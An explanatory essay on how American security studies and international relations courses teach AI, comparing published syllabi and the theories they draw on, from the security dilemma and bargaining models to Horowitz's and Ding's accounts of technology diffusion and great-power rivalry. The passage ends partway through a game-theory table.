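# How security studies and international relations courses teach artificial intelligence

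## What do these courses cover, and which ideas do they assume?

International relations (IR) is the study of how states and other actors deal with one another. Security studies is the part of IR concerned with war, the threat of force and how states protect themselves. Over the past decade, instructors in both have added artificial intelligence (AI) to older subjects such as nuclear weapons and cyber attacks. They teach it in political science departments, in schools of international affairs, and in the staff and war colleges where armed forces educate their officers. For example, Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and National Security* (2026), a reading supplement for instructors, covers military AI and autonomous weapons, technology competition between great powers, AI companies, cyber strategy, and the governance of online platforms.

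Students in these courses often have to make a decision on paper. At the Harvard Kennedy School, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, has students take the role of officials and teaches them about export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods to certain countries) and the guardrails that the United States and China might each accept. Krause's Georgia Tech syllabus, *International Affairs and Technology Policy Making* (2026), requires a memo of four to six pages that lays out options, recommends one and explains how to carry it out. Students learn to choose among policy instruments that include export controls, alliances, norms and treaties. For AI, they might have to decide whether the United States should sell its most advanced chips to China, withhold them, or seek a treaty on what both countries do with them.

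Officials face the same choice. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that American firms could sell high-end AI chips to China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Six months later, Bresnick objected in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Washington might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term calm with China.

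These courses teach *about* AI. Teaching *with* AI tools is a separate matter, and *What Politics and IR can teach AI pedagogy* (Duck of Minerva, 2026), written by British lecturers, observed that it had drawn more attention in the discipline.

### Chips and compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that the American company Nvidia once sold mainly for video games. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told college teachers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and Geopolitics* (2025) that GPUs suit both game graphics and machine learning because they run thousands of calculations at once. The chips need data centers, which need electricity, cooling and building permits. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, so a war over the island could interrupt the world's supply. Kreps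 calls such points in a supply chain chokepoints, and China holds some too, notably in rare earths.

### The concepts behind the readings

Much of the theory on these reading lists is not about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot, 2018) is a syllabus for self-study that instructors can also shorten for their courses. Zwetsloot groups the theory under a few strategic concepts and warns that almost none of the readings on them mention AI. Some instructors expect students to know this kind of theory already. Lindsay's (2023) graduate seminar, *Emerging Tech and Intl Sec*, assumes a working understanding of the origins of wars, alliances and international institutions. Other instructors teach the theory first. For example, *Emerging Technology and International Security* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) schedules IR theory, innovation and diffusion before any particular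 new technology.

The courses start from anarchy. Introductory slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) use the word to mean only that no power stands above states, not that there is chaos. No court or police force can therefore make states keep a promise. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Japan before the Second World War, which drove into China and Southeast Asia partly because no authority could guarantee its access to supplies in wartime.

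Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why states under anarchy can fail to cooperate even when they want the same thing. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will take the rabbit. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so cheating is the only rational move in a single round, though repeated play can change this. Jervis concludes from the two games that cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm, cheating gains little, a breakdown in cooperation would hurt both sides, and each side expects the other to keep its word.

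The next idea is the security dilemma, which Jervis names in his title. In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were partly right but overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

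He also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a railway, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built one, they would spend a good deal of money and the railways would cancel each other out. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build. A student writing a memo about chips could easily make the same omission.

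Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening consequences that outweigh its gain. In *Emerging Technology + International Security*, the slides for the MIT course, Lin-Greenberg (2024) distinguishes it from compellence, which aims to change a rival's behavior, and says the credibility of both depends on capability and resolve. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have meant war with the United States. Assurance is the accompanying promise not to harm a rival that complies. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles and pledged not to invade Cuba. Zwetsloot describes how hard it is to threaten and assure at once, since a state wants to look unyielding without seeming to have unlimited aims.

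The right mix of threats and restraint depends on what the rival wants. If it arms out of fear, threats increase the fear and both sides keep arming. If it wants to expand, restraint may encourage it. After 1918 Britain, and to a lesser extent France, took care not to provoke Germany because they believed that more skillful conciliation could have prevented the First World War. Jervis argues that both sides could have felt secure under this policy if Germany had accepted the status quo, but it did not. Much of the dispute over AI chips depends on a similar guess about what China wants, which can't be determined from the theory.

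The offense-defense balance describes whether the available technology makes attacking easier or harder than defending. Jervis breaks this into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of attacking forces. Where defense is cheaper, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the build-up levels off. The second is whether the side that strikes first does better. European leaders before 1914 had watched Bismarck win short, cheap wars and concluded that it did, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis adds that a state can arm without alarming its neighbors only if they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a condition that matters for software.

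Lin-Greenberg gives his students reasons to distrust the concept of an offense-defense balance. The balance may differ between land, sea and air, definitions of it tend to be circular, and people often misjudge it. He also quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who argues that wars result from policy rather than from types of weapons. AI seems especially hard to classify as favoring offense or defense, because a program that finds software flaws can help defenders patch them and attackers exploit them.

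### Bargaining, and why it fails

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why rational states fight. War is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose they dispute something worth 1, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off. In general, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs.

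Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states miss this range. The first is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. In 1904 the Russians underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal exists but at least one side would have reason to break it later. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. States are in the same position when striking first gives a large advantage. In the example above, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if it waits for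 B to attack. A will then refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65, and B only if A gets at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases have been common, or that July 1914 was one. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and so aggravate other causes of war.

Fearon considers preventive war more common. A rising state cannot commit itself to modest demands once it is strong, so a declining one may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight both states give to the future. The declining state fears the terms it would have to accept in a later peace more than it fears a later attack. Powell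 (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, large and rapid shifts in power, which explains why the theory appeals to people who expect AI to produce such a shift.

Fearon's argument also limits what the security dilemma can explain. He grants that it may well cause arms races, but mutual suspicion and a stock of weapons do not explain why two governments failed to find a less destructive alternative to war. A student who shows that the United States and China are in a security dilemma over AI has therefore not shown that they are likely to fight.

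### How technologies spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice among states, or within one economy or army. It takes more than access to the invention, as Lin-Greenberg shows with the machine gun. Manufacturers at first lacked the materials and precision to make it, while officers clung to the ideal of the gentleman soldier and disliked what the gun implied about courage. European armies used it in colonial wars but fully grasped its effects only in the First World War. Zwetsloot notes that if rivals copy quickly, there is less reason to invest in being first, but nobody can build a large lead, which may make the contest more intense.

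A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The MIT course has a session on dynamite, which is used to blast tunnels and to make bombs. Some writers apply the term to any technology with good and bad uses, so its meaning depends on the author. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, is used across the whole economy and keeps improving. The categories overlap, but dynamite is only dual-use because it never reorganized the economy as electricity did. AI belongs to both categories. This complicates the usual view that arms spending takes resources from everything else, because investment in AI can earn a commercial return.

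### Three schools and one announcement

Introductory courses sort IR theory into three schools, which Lin-Greenberg compares by their view of technology. Realists hold that states under anarchy seek security above all, and that technology matters insofar as it shifts power. Critics say realists ignore what happens inside states. Liberals (the term is unrelated to party politics) look at individuals, markets, law and international organizations, and expect countries that depend on each other to have more reason to keep the peace. Lin-Greenberg suggests that technology may help with that. Critics of liberalism reply that international organizations merely reflect the interests of powerful states. Constructivists hold that shared norms and ideas shape what states want and what a technology means to them. Their critics usually ask who gets to shape the norms.

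Realists, liberals and constructivists would interpret the chip announcement of December 2025 differently. A realist would ask how the sales change the balance between the two countries, and would care little about the 25 percent if the chips strengthened China's armed forces. Another realist might favor the sales as a way to keep Chinese firms dependent on an American supplier. A liberal would welcome trade that gives both governments something to lose, but might worry that it depends on one president's decision rather than an agreed rule. A constructivist would notice that Washington had begun to treat the chips as merchandise after recently treating the same hardware as a danger. FDD also relays reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips, which fits the realist expectation that states avoid dependence on a rival and is harder for a liberal to explain.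 None of the schools settles whether the sale was wise, and Lin-Greenberg tells his students that scholars now mostly work on narrower questions.

### What a syllabus can show

Most of the public evidence about this teaching consists of syllabi. A syllabus shows what an instructor assigned, in what order, and what counts toward the grade, but not what anyone said in class. The MIT OpenCourseWare syllabus describes a discussion course in which students should criticize the readings and not just summarize them, so including a text does not show that the instructor agrees with it. The slides for this course are also available, and they list many doubts about the offense-defense balance that readers could not infer from the titles of the readings. In an interview published with the course, Lin-Greenberg says that students pitch a product as if to investors because many of them will go on to work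 in technology companies.

Counting titles can also mislead. Krause lists more optional readings in some weeks than in others, and explains that the longer lists offer a wider choice of sources, not extra work. Zwetsloot says his selection leans heavily toward Western perspectives and largely leaves out economic competition. It grew out of a two-week workshop on arms control and arms races, so its gaps are weak evidence about the wider field. Public syllabi are also the ones that instructors or universities chose to post, and they may not resemble the rest. Only students' exams, essays or later work could show what they learned.

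## What do published American syllabi contain?

Remco Zwetsloot compiled his self-study syllabus in July 2018, two months after he ran a research bootcamp at Yale on arms control and arms races. Arms control is any restraint on weapons, agreed or tacit, between rivals that is meant to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. In an arms race, each side builds up its weapons because the other does. Zwetsloot found little research that connected either subject to AI, so he drew most of the syllabus from older work.

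Zwetsloot's syllabus has three parts. The first introduces AI as a security problem through general reports, Paul Scharre's *Army of None* on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), and the national AI strategies of China, the United States, Russia and Europe. The second covers theory under six headings, from bargaining to norms and institutions. One heading is verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Zwetsloot notes that states often make no agreement if nobody can observe compliance.

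The third and longest part applies this theory to arms control, races, and comparisons between AI and other technologies. Writers disagree about what counts as arms control. Some mean cuts in the number of weapons, while Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin would count even a purchase of arms if it led both sides to hold back. Zwetsloot recommends their book from the early 1960s as the best introduction. He could list only three papers on an AI race as such, and he thought none went very deep, so he added economists' models of competition between firms. Early models treated a patent race as a single contest that ended with one discovery. In later ones, firms compete over a sequence of innovations and may try to drive their rivals out of the market. A student who calls AI a race has to decide which kind they mean, because a lead in the second kind may not last.

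Zwetsloot also warns against loose analogies. He thinks that saying AI is like electricity explains little, but that it can help to compare one specific problem, such as verifying limits on an AI application, with the same problem in biotechnology.

Besides economic competition, he largely left out industrial policy, domestic politics and the long-term governance of AI. As a result, the syllabus has no readings on export controls or compute, which are major topics in several later courses. He planned to revise it every few months, but the public copy is still version 1.

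### Four courses, four designs

MIT's undergraduate course on emerging technology treats AI as one technology among many. The MIT OpenCourseWare calendar for fall 2024 lists 26 sessions, of which two are on AI, one is on drones and autonomous weapons, and three are on the internet and social media. Students first spend seven sessions on theory and two on the historical cases of dynamite and stealth aircraft. After that, most sessions cover a single technology and its effects on international security.

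The MIT OpenCourseWare reading list requires five works for the AI sessions: an article by Jon Lindsay on the institutions that military automation depends on, one by Elsa Kania on the Chinese military, a chapter of Christian Brose's *The Kill Chain*, a magazine primer on machine learning, and a case study of facial recognition in China. Representatives of the U.S. Air Force's AI Accelerator also gave guest talks. The session on drones assigns two articles from the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, one on why drones work and one on why they fail, along with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The course has no session on semiconductors and no reading on a treaty about AI, which is reasonable for a survey that also covers gene editing and 3D printing.

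Lindsay's graduate seminar at Georgia Tech, *Science, Technology, and National Security* (Lindsay 2024), assigns eight books for eight meetings in spring 2025, on the theme of automation. Students begin with the *Iliad*, which he uses as a baseline for how people experienced war long before digital technology. They then read Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a history of control systems before cybernetics, a history of information security, Jeffrey Ding on how technologies spread through economies, and Fiona Cunningham on China's information-age weapons. AI on the battlefield first comes up in the seventh meeting, with Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot*. The last book is on the ethics of violent technologies.

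Students write two or three pages on every book, and for each meeting one student also reviews an additional title for the others. Chris Miller's *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, is one of these titles, so only one student has to read it. Lindsay changes the theme each time he offers the seminar. The 2025 version teaches students to see AI as one of many machines that people have feared or trusted too much, but some other courses would better prepare them to write a memo on this year's chip rules.

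Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), organizes his course by jurisdiction. *A syllabus for the new global politics* sets out its fourteen weeks on "Clashing Information Orders", taught in fall 2024. Students first learn how machine learning, chip supply chains and the internet work. They then spend two weeks each on the United States, China and the European Union, with one week on each power's domestic information economy and one on how it projects power abroad. After that, the course covers the conflicts between them, with a week each on AI, semiconductors and the internet.

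The course is based on weaponized interdependence, Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for a state's use of its central position in an economic network to watch or cut off others. Farrell assigns their article in the first week and their book *Underground Empire* throughout, along with *Chip War*. He admits to assigning a lot of his own work and encourages students to disagree with it. Each week opens with questions. For AI, he asks what an arms race is, whether there is one over AI and, if so, what kind. For semiconductors, he asks whether there is any room for cooperation. The syllabus covers autonomous weapons only in an optional reading and does not cover arms control treaties.

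Students in Stanford's *Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition* choose much of the material themselves. In fall 2024, they had no required texts after the first lesson. They received a list of policy documents for each class, used AI tools to get through them, and interviewed about 40 people for a team project on a problem from a government sponsor. Blank (2025), in *Teaching National Security Policy with AI*, describes six of the teams. One worked for the National Security Council on how the United States could generate enough energy for AI computing over the next five years. Another asked which economic tools would best help the Defense Department compete with China, if it were given any. A third worked on an Energy Department AI program, and a fourth studied whether AI could speed up decisions across the whole government.

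The same course was more conventional in 2021. Blank, who designed it with Joe Felter and Raj Shah, published that year's readings for the class on AI, which came a week after one on semiconductors. Students read Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* alongside a *Wired* article about an AI cold war, followed by studies of Chinese and Russian strategy and documents from three American administrations. They could then write about 100 words on whether "arms race" was the right lens. The guest speakers all worked, or had worked, for Defense Department offices that buy or develop AI. Nobody can make the same list for 2024 because each team found its own material, and two teams in one classroom may have learned different things about AI and China.

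### Courses from 2025 and 2026

More recent syllabi give AI more room. At Georgia Tech, the official description of one introductory course, INTA 2040, changed within a year. For spring 2026, Kosal (2025), in *Science, Tech, & Intl Affairs*, described the course as an overview of how science and technology affect states and societies, and named no particular technology. For fall 2026, Krause (2026), in *Science, Technology, and International Affairs*, describes a course on strategic competition and lists competition between states over AI first in the catalog description. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Kosal's short description doesn't list the technologies covered in class.

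Krause plans to spend three or four of the course's fifteen weeks on AI. Those weeks cover what AI can and cannot do; great power competition; compute, data and talent as strategic resources; and the debate over governance and autonomous weapons. Students spend two earlier weeks on nuclear weapons so that they can later ask which lessons of nuclear governance apply to AI. Krause asks the same questions about every technology: how it works, why it matters strategically, who the main actors are, what governance exists, and what the trade-offs are. His more advanced spring 2026 course, the one with the policy memo, starts from the policy instruments instead. In that course he argues that lasting advantage often comes more from chokepoints and dependence than from innovation.

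Other new courses place the geopolitics of AI inside a wider study of its politics. *Politics of AI* (Paci, 2026), a Stanford summer course, spends two of its sixteen sessions on geopolitics, one on competition between the United States and China over compute and the other on developing countries and control over data. The rest covers subjects such as jobs, elections, lobbying, regulation and the siting of data centers. Farrell's *The political economy of AI* is a draft syllabus of similar breadth for master's students in international policy, probably for fall 2025, since its newest readings date from that year. It begins with AI's inputs (capital, chips, energy and human knowledge), moves to its effects on markets, government and culture, and then turns to conflicts, with one week on geopolitics. Students in these two courses would learn that governments are also under pressure from workers,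 firms and voters, which a course on rivalry between states can easily leave out.

A course at Davidson College draws heavily on Farrell's draft syllabus but reorders it toward moral philosophy and game theory. Carnegie Mellon's half-semester course for fall 2026, *Race for the Future* (2026), emphasizes rivalry in its title but also covers how the United States and China rely on each other. Columbia's course on AI policy (2026), which lists geopolitics among many other problems, had filled all 25 of its places by mid-August.

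The table compares the courses whose syllabi give enough detail. A "no" means only that the topic does not appear in the published document.

| Syllabus | Time on AI | Main texts | Export controls | Compute | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot, 2018 | All | Schelling and Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control*; Scharre, *Army of None* | No | No | Yes, at length |
| MIT OpenCourseWare, fall 2024 | 3 of 26 sessions, including drones and autonomous weapons | Articles; Brose, *The Kill Chain* | No | No | Only the law of war |
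| Farrell, SAIS, fall 2024 | 2 of 14 weeks, plus 2 on chips | *Underground Empire*; *Chip War* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stanford, fall 2024 | Depends on the team's project | None after lesson 1 | No | One project, on energy | No |
| Lindsay, spring 2025 | 1 of 8 meetings; automation throughout | Eight books, from Homer to Payne | Only through one student's review of *Chip War* | Same | No |
| Paci, summer 2026 | All; 2 of 16 sessions on geopolitics | Articles; chapters of *Chip War* | Yes | Yes | No |
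| Krause, fall 2026 | 3–4 of 15 weeks | Not public; *Chip War* recommended | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly nuclear |

Only Krause's syllabus covers both chips and treaties. Of the two topics, Zwetsloot's includes only treaties, while Farrell's and Paci's include only chips. Most of these courses therefore prepare students for only one side of the choice between withholding chips and negotiating limits on their use.

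The reading lists also overlap more than the course designs suggest. *Chip War* is assigned at three universities, in the syllabi of Farrell, Paci, Krause and Lindsay, and Farrell's newer draft includes a chapter of it. Both of Farrell's courses require Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech on technology. The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the U.S. government, is on the lists at MIT, SAIS and Stanford. The instructors also assign one another's work. Students at MIT and SAIS read Lindsay, and Farrell's draft includes an article that Zwetsloot wrote with Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding.

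### How old are the readings?

Subtracting the median publication year of the required readings from the year of the class gives a rough idea of how current a course is. The five works in MIT's AI sessions date from 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023, so the median is 2020, four years before the class. In the session on drones and autonomous weapons, the median is 2018, a lag of six years. Lindsay's seminar opens with Homer, but the other seven books on its reading list have a median date of 2021, also four years before the class.

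Farrell's readings are newer. In the two AI weeks of his 2024 course, the required readings he dates have a median year of 2023, a year before the class. The eight readings in the weeks on chips and geopolitics in his newer draft date from 2018 to 2025, with a median lag of about a year and a half.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of source. The MIT list leans on journal articles and books, which take years to publish, while Farrell uses think-tank reports, congressional testimony and magazine essays. These are more current, but fewer have gone through academic review, and some of their authors have a stake in the policy. For example, Farrell assigns 2023 testimony on China by Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

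Fearon's 1995 article on bargaining, which MIT students read two sessions before AI, explains the commitment problem as well now as it did then. But works that describe what AI can do, or what the law allows, age much faster. Four of the five MIT readings on AI came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so only one could discuss the systems that students were using two years later.

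Paci's session on compute, scheduled for July 27, 2026, illustrates what such a lag leaves out. The required readings are chapters of *Chip War* (2022) and Farrell and Newman's article on weaponized interdependence (2019). Both predate President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow chip sales to China. Students would learn how a state can cut a rival off from a network it controls, but not why it might sell access instead or what it would give up by doing so. Paci also lists an optional policy brief on export controls, which may fill this gap.

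Some instructors leave room for new material. Farrell kept the last week of his 2024 course empty because, he explained, the field moves fast. Krause posts the weekly readings for INTA 2040 on the course website and may change them during the semester. A published syllabus can therefore make a course look more dated than it was.

### Has anyone counted?

No one appears to have published a systematic count of how often IR syllabi include AI, or a survey of whether IR faculty teach it. The courses described here are examples from a handful of well-known universities, and three of the courses are from Georgia Tech. They can't show what share of American students encounter the subject.

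The most obvious place to look is the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, which regularly polls IR scholars. For *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney 2025), the project contacted 5,332 scholars in the United States, and 726 answered at least one question. The poll covered President Trump's first hundred days, Taiwan, tariffs and foreign aid, and had no question about AI. Scholars could choose their main area of research from twenty named fields, which included religion and global health but not technology. Those who work on AI presumably chose international security, the largest group at 26.5 percent, or "other", at 7.9 percent. *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues 2026), the next report found in the series, was about the Iran war.

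TRIP could find out whether AI has reached the courses that most students take, or remains confined to electives like those above, by adding one question to its longer faculty survey. According to TRIP's *Faculty Survey Methodology*, the project has run this survey every two to five years since 2004, in more than two dozen countries, with questions about teaching and especially about introductory IR courses.

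Other political science surveys cover AI as a classroom tool. *Surveying the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Political Science Education* (2024) analyzes two American Political Science Association surveys on how language models affect teaching and assessment. *Teaching and Learning Political Science in the Era of AI* (2026) reviews faculty surveys and 42 papers, and finds that most instructors are skeptical of AI tools but believe students must learn to engage with them. Its six themes include cheating, assignment redesign and career preparation, but not the place of AI in the curriculum.

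Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations* reviews what IR scholars have written about AI and finds four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. The syllabi above cover the balance of power far more consistently than disinformation, which MIT and SAIS treat mostly under social media and the internet. But scholars don't always teach what they publish, so Bode's review can't replace a count of courses.

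## Is AI taught as a race between great powers?

Some security studies and IR courses present AI as a race between great powers, or ask students whether it is one. Other courses teach great power rivalry and leave AI out. *Great Power Competition* (Anderson, 2024) lists readings for 14 sessions of a master's seminar at George Washington University, and none of the titles mentions AI. Technology shares one session with geography, and that week's questions are mostly about the offense-defense balance and Taiwan. Students there could study AI in another course, since the university's faculty page *Jeffrey Ding* lists his course on emerging technology, AI and international politics.

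Winning a race matters only if the winner gets something that the loser can't soon get too. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding have written accounts of technology and national power that bear on this, with Horowitz writing mainly about armies and Ding about whole economies.

### Does the first mover keep its lead?

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon like a missile or a tank. An army therefore benefits only from what it builds with AI and how it reorganizes to use it. Horowitz's theory of "adoption capacity" predicts how fast a military innovation will spread based on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organization that adopts it.

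The aircraft carrier shows why disruption matters. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and strike on its own. Even after everyone understood this, carriers were hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent with them after two decades of work.

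Horowitz then considers two ways military AI might develop. In one, armies mostly adapt commercial AI. Companies all over the world have a reason to copy a profitable technology, so it spreads quickly and nobody stays ahead for long. This happened with railways in the 19th century, when demand for freight transport produced dense networks in many countries and no army could keep a rail advantage. Armies with similar tools can still differ greatly in how they use them. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but only the Germans had worked out how to combine them in a fast offensive.

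If the most important uses of AI have no civilian equivalent, the first country to develop them would keep its advantage for longer, because a rival would have to steal the technology or work it out from what it could observe. Software that coordinates an entire battle might be an example of such a use.

How AI spreads also depends on the price of compute. A trained model is software, which is easy to copy and fairly cheap to run, but training it takes a lot of hardware. If training stays too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. Horowitz did not predict in 2018 whether it would. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he goes further and expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

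Horowitz expects a security dilemma whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. Like Zwetsloot, he doubts that fast copying would ease the competition, because each government would have to hurry just to keep up. If AI spreads slowly, each fears that its rival will gain a lasting lead. Governments also can't watch a rival's progress in AI as they can watch an aircraft carrier under construction, so they tend to assume the worst.

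In this account, the main danger for the United States is repeating the British navy's mistake. Horowitz points out that the U.S. Navy spent its money on a drone that refuels piloted aircraft when it could have developed an armed, stealthy one. China could gain ground in Asia even without better technology if its commanders were more willing to let algorithms help run a battle. Countries with money but few potential soldiers, such as Israel, Australia and Singapore, also have good reason to invest.

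Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems that each do a single task, and expected these to matter most to armies over the next two decades. This part of the article is now dated, because the leading models handle many kinds of task. He set general AI aside after saying that a race to it would have a finish line only if the first country to get there could lock in its lead, which he thought unlikely.

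### Ding's argument for adoption

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Lindsay assigns, examines why economic leadership has passed from one country to another. The conventional answer is that the leader dominates innovation in the most important new industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, attributed economic leadership to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more, and that the country that spreads them through its whole economy gains the most, even if others invented them. This takes decades and many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry. Ding calls the schools and training programs that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure."

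He concentrates on the economy because economic strength is the easiest kind of power to convert into other kinds, as he explains in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. According to an excerpt from an article by Paul Scharre, published by CNAS (2021), Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790 and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

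Ding's first case is Britain between 1760 and 1840. Other accounts credit its leadership in textiles and steam engines, but Ding told The Wire China that the key technology was cheap iron, which made early mechanization possible. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable that includes Ding's reply to his reviewers, summarizes the rest of the evidence. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, while mechanics' institutes offered night lectures. Mechanization and the factory system then spread across many industries.

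In the second case, the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century. If leading sectors determined which country rose, Germany should have overtaken Britain, because it had the strongest chemical industry and excellent scientists. But American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans. Ding attributes the rise in American productivity to the spread of these technologies.

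The third case is the most useful test because a predicted change of leadership didn't happen. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding finds that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and that they did too little to change services in Japan. American productivity grew rapidly in the 1990s. Ding also uses statistics from a larger group of countries to test whether training in software engineering correlates with wider use of computers.

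### What the critics say

David Kang has a simpler explanation for Japan, that it had too few people. By his figures, Japan had about a third of the American population, so each Japanese person would have had to produce three times as much as an American for the economies to be equal in size. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

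Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population, a more accurate figure, and that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent. China's total output is now about 65 percent of the American level, so Ding thinks it still has further to go than Japan did.

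Those two figures for Japan can't use the same prices. With half as many people each producing 85 percent as much, Japan's economy would have been a little over 40 percent the size of the American one, not 71 percent. The 71 percent makes sense at market exchange rates, which greatly raised Japan's total when the yen was strong, and so does the 65 percent for China. China's economy is already bigger than the American one if we adjust for its lower prices. Anderson's students discuss which method to use when comparing great powers, and they read the Michael Beckley article from which Ding takes his approach to measuring power. On size alone, Kang's argument looks stronger than Ding allows, though China is far behind on efficiency by either method.

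Ding persuades Drezner that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but Drezner doubts that the theory helps much with prediction. We can call electricity a general-purpose technology in hindsight, but we have to guess about AI, and Ding himself calls technological forecasting speculative. Drezner adds that if a transfer of power begins decades before anyone can see it, few politicians will have a reason to act in time. He also finds no politics in the book, although the spread of a technology always has winners and losers.

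Ding suggests further research on the politics of spreading a technology. The benefits are thinly distributed, whereas a policy that favors one key industry has a smaller group of obvious winners. Decentralized countries may be better at spreading technology because their schools can respond sooner when employers need new skills.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to recognize good skill infrastructure before we know who succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He says the institutions changed from night lectures to computer science degrees but always widened the supply of engineers. That is a fair answer about the past, but a government can't use it to identify which of today's programs will work. Victor Seow, a historian, raises a related measurement problem. A country may build a high-speed railway that people don't use much, and companies that say in a survey that they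 have adopted AI could also be making little use of it.

Wei and Solingen also think the book covers too little about other countries. A state may adopt a technology widely and still depend on foreign suppliers, and that dependence makes it possible to use chips as a weapon.

In an interview on April 30, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), Ding considered the United States better placed than China in AI because more of its institutions can train ordinary AI engineers and its universities have closer ties with industry. Cloud computing makes it easier to put AI models to work, but many Chinese companies still did not use it. He recommended that governments support other ways to learn AI engineering, such as community college courses.

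Horowitz and Ding agree that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. But their theories cover different timescales and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same country. For example, China might reorganize its army around AI within a few years while most of its companies adopt it slowly. Horowitz's theory would then give the United States reason to worry, but Ding's would be fairly reassuring.

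### Two games that need different policies

Jervis's prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt help explain what is at stake in a race. Suppose the United States and China can each develop AI carefully or rush. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

Prisoner's dilemma:

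| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
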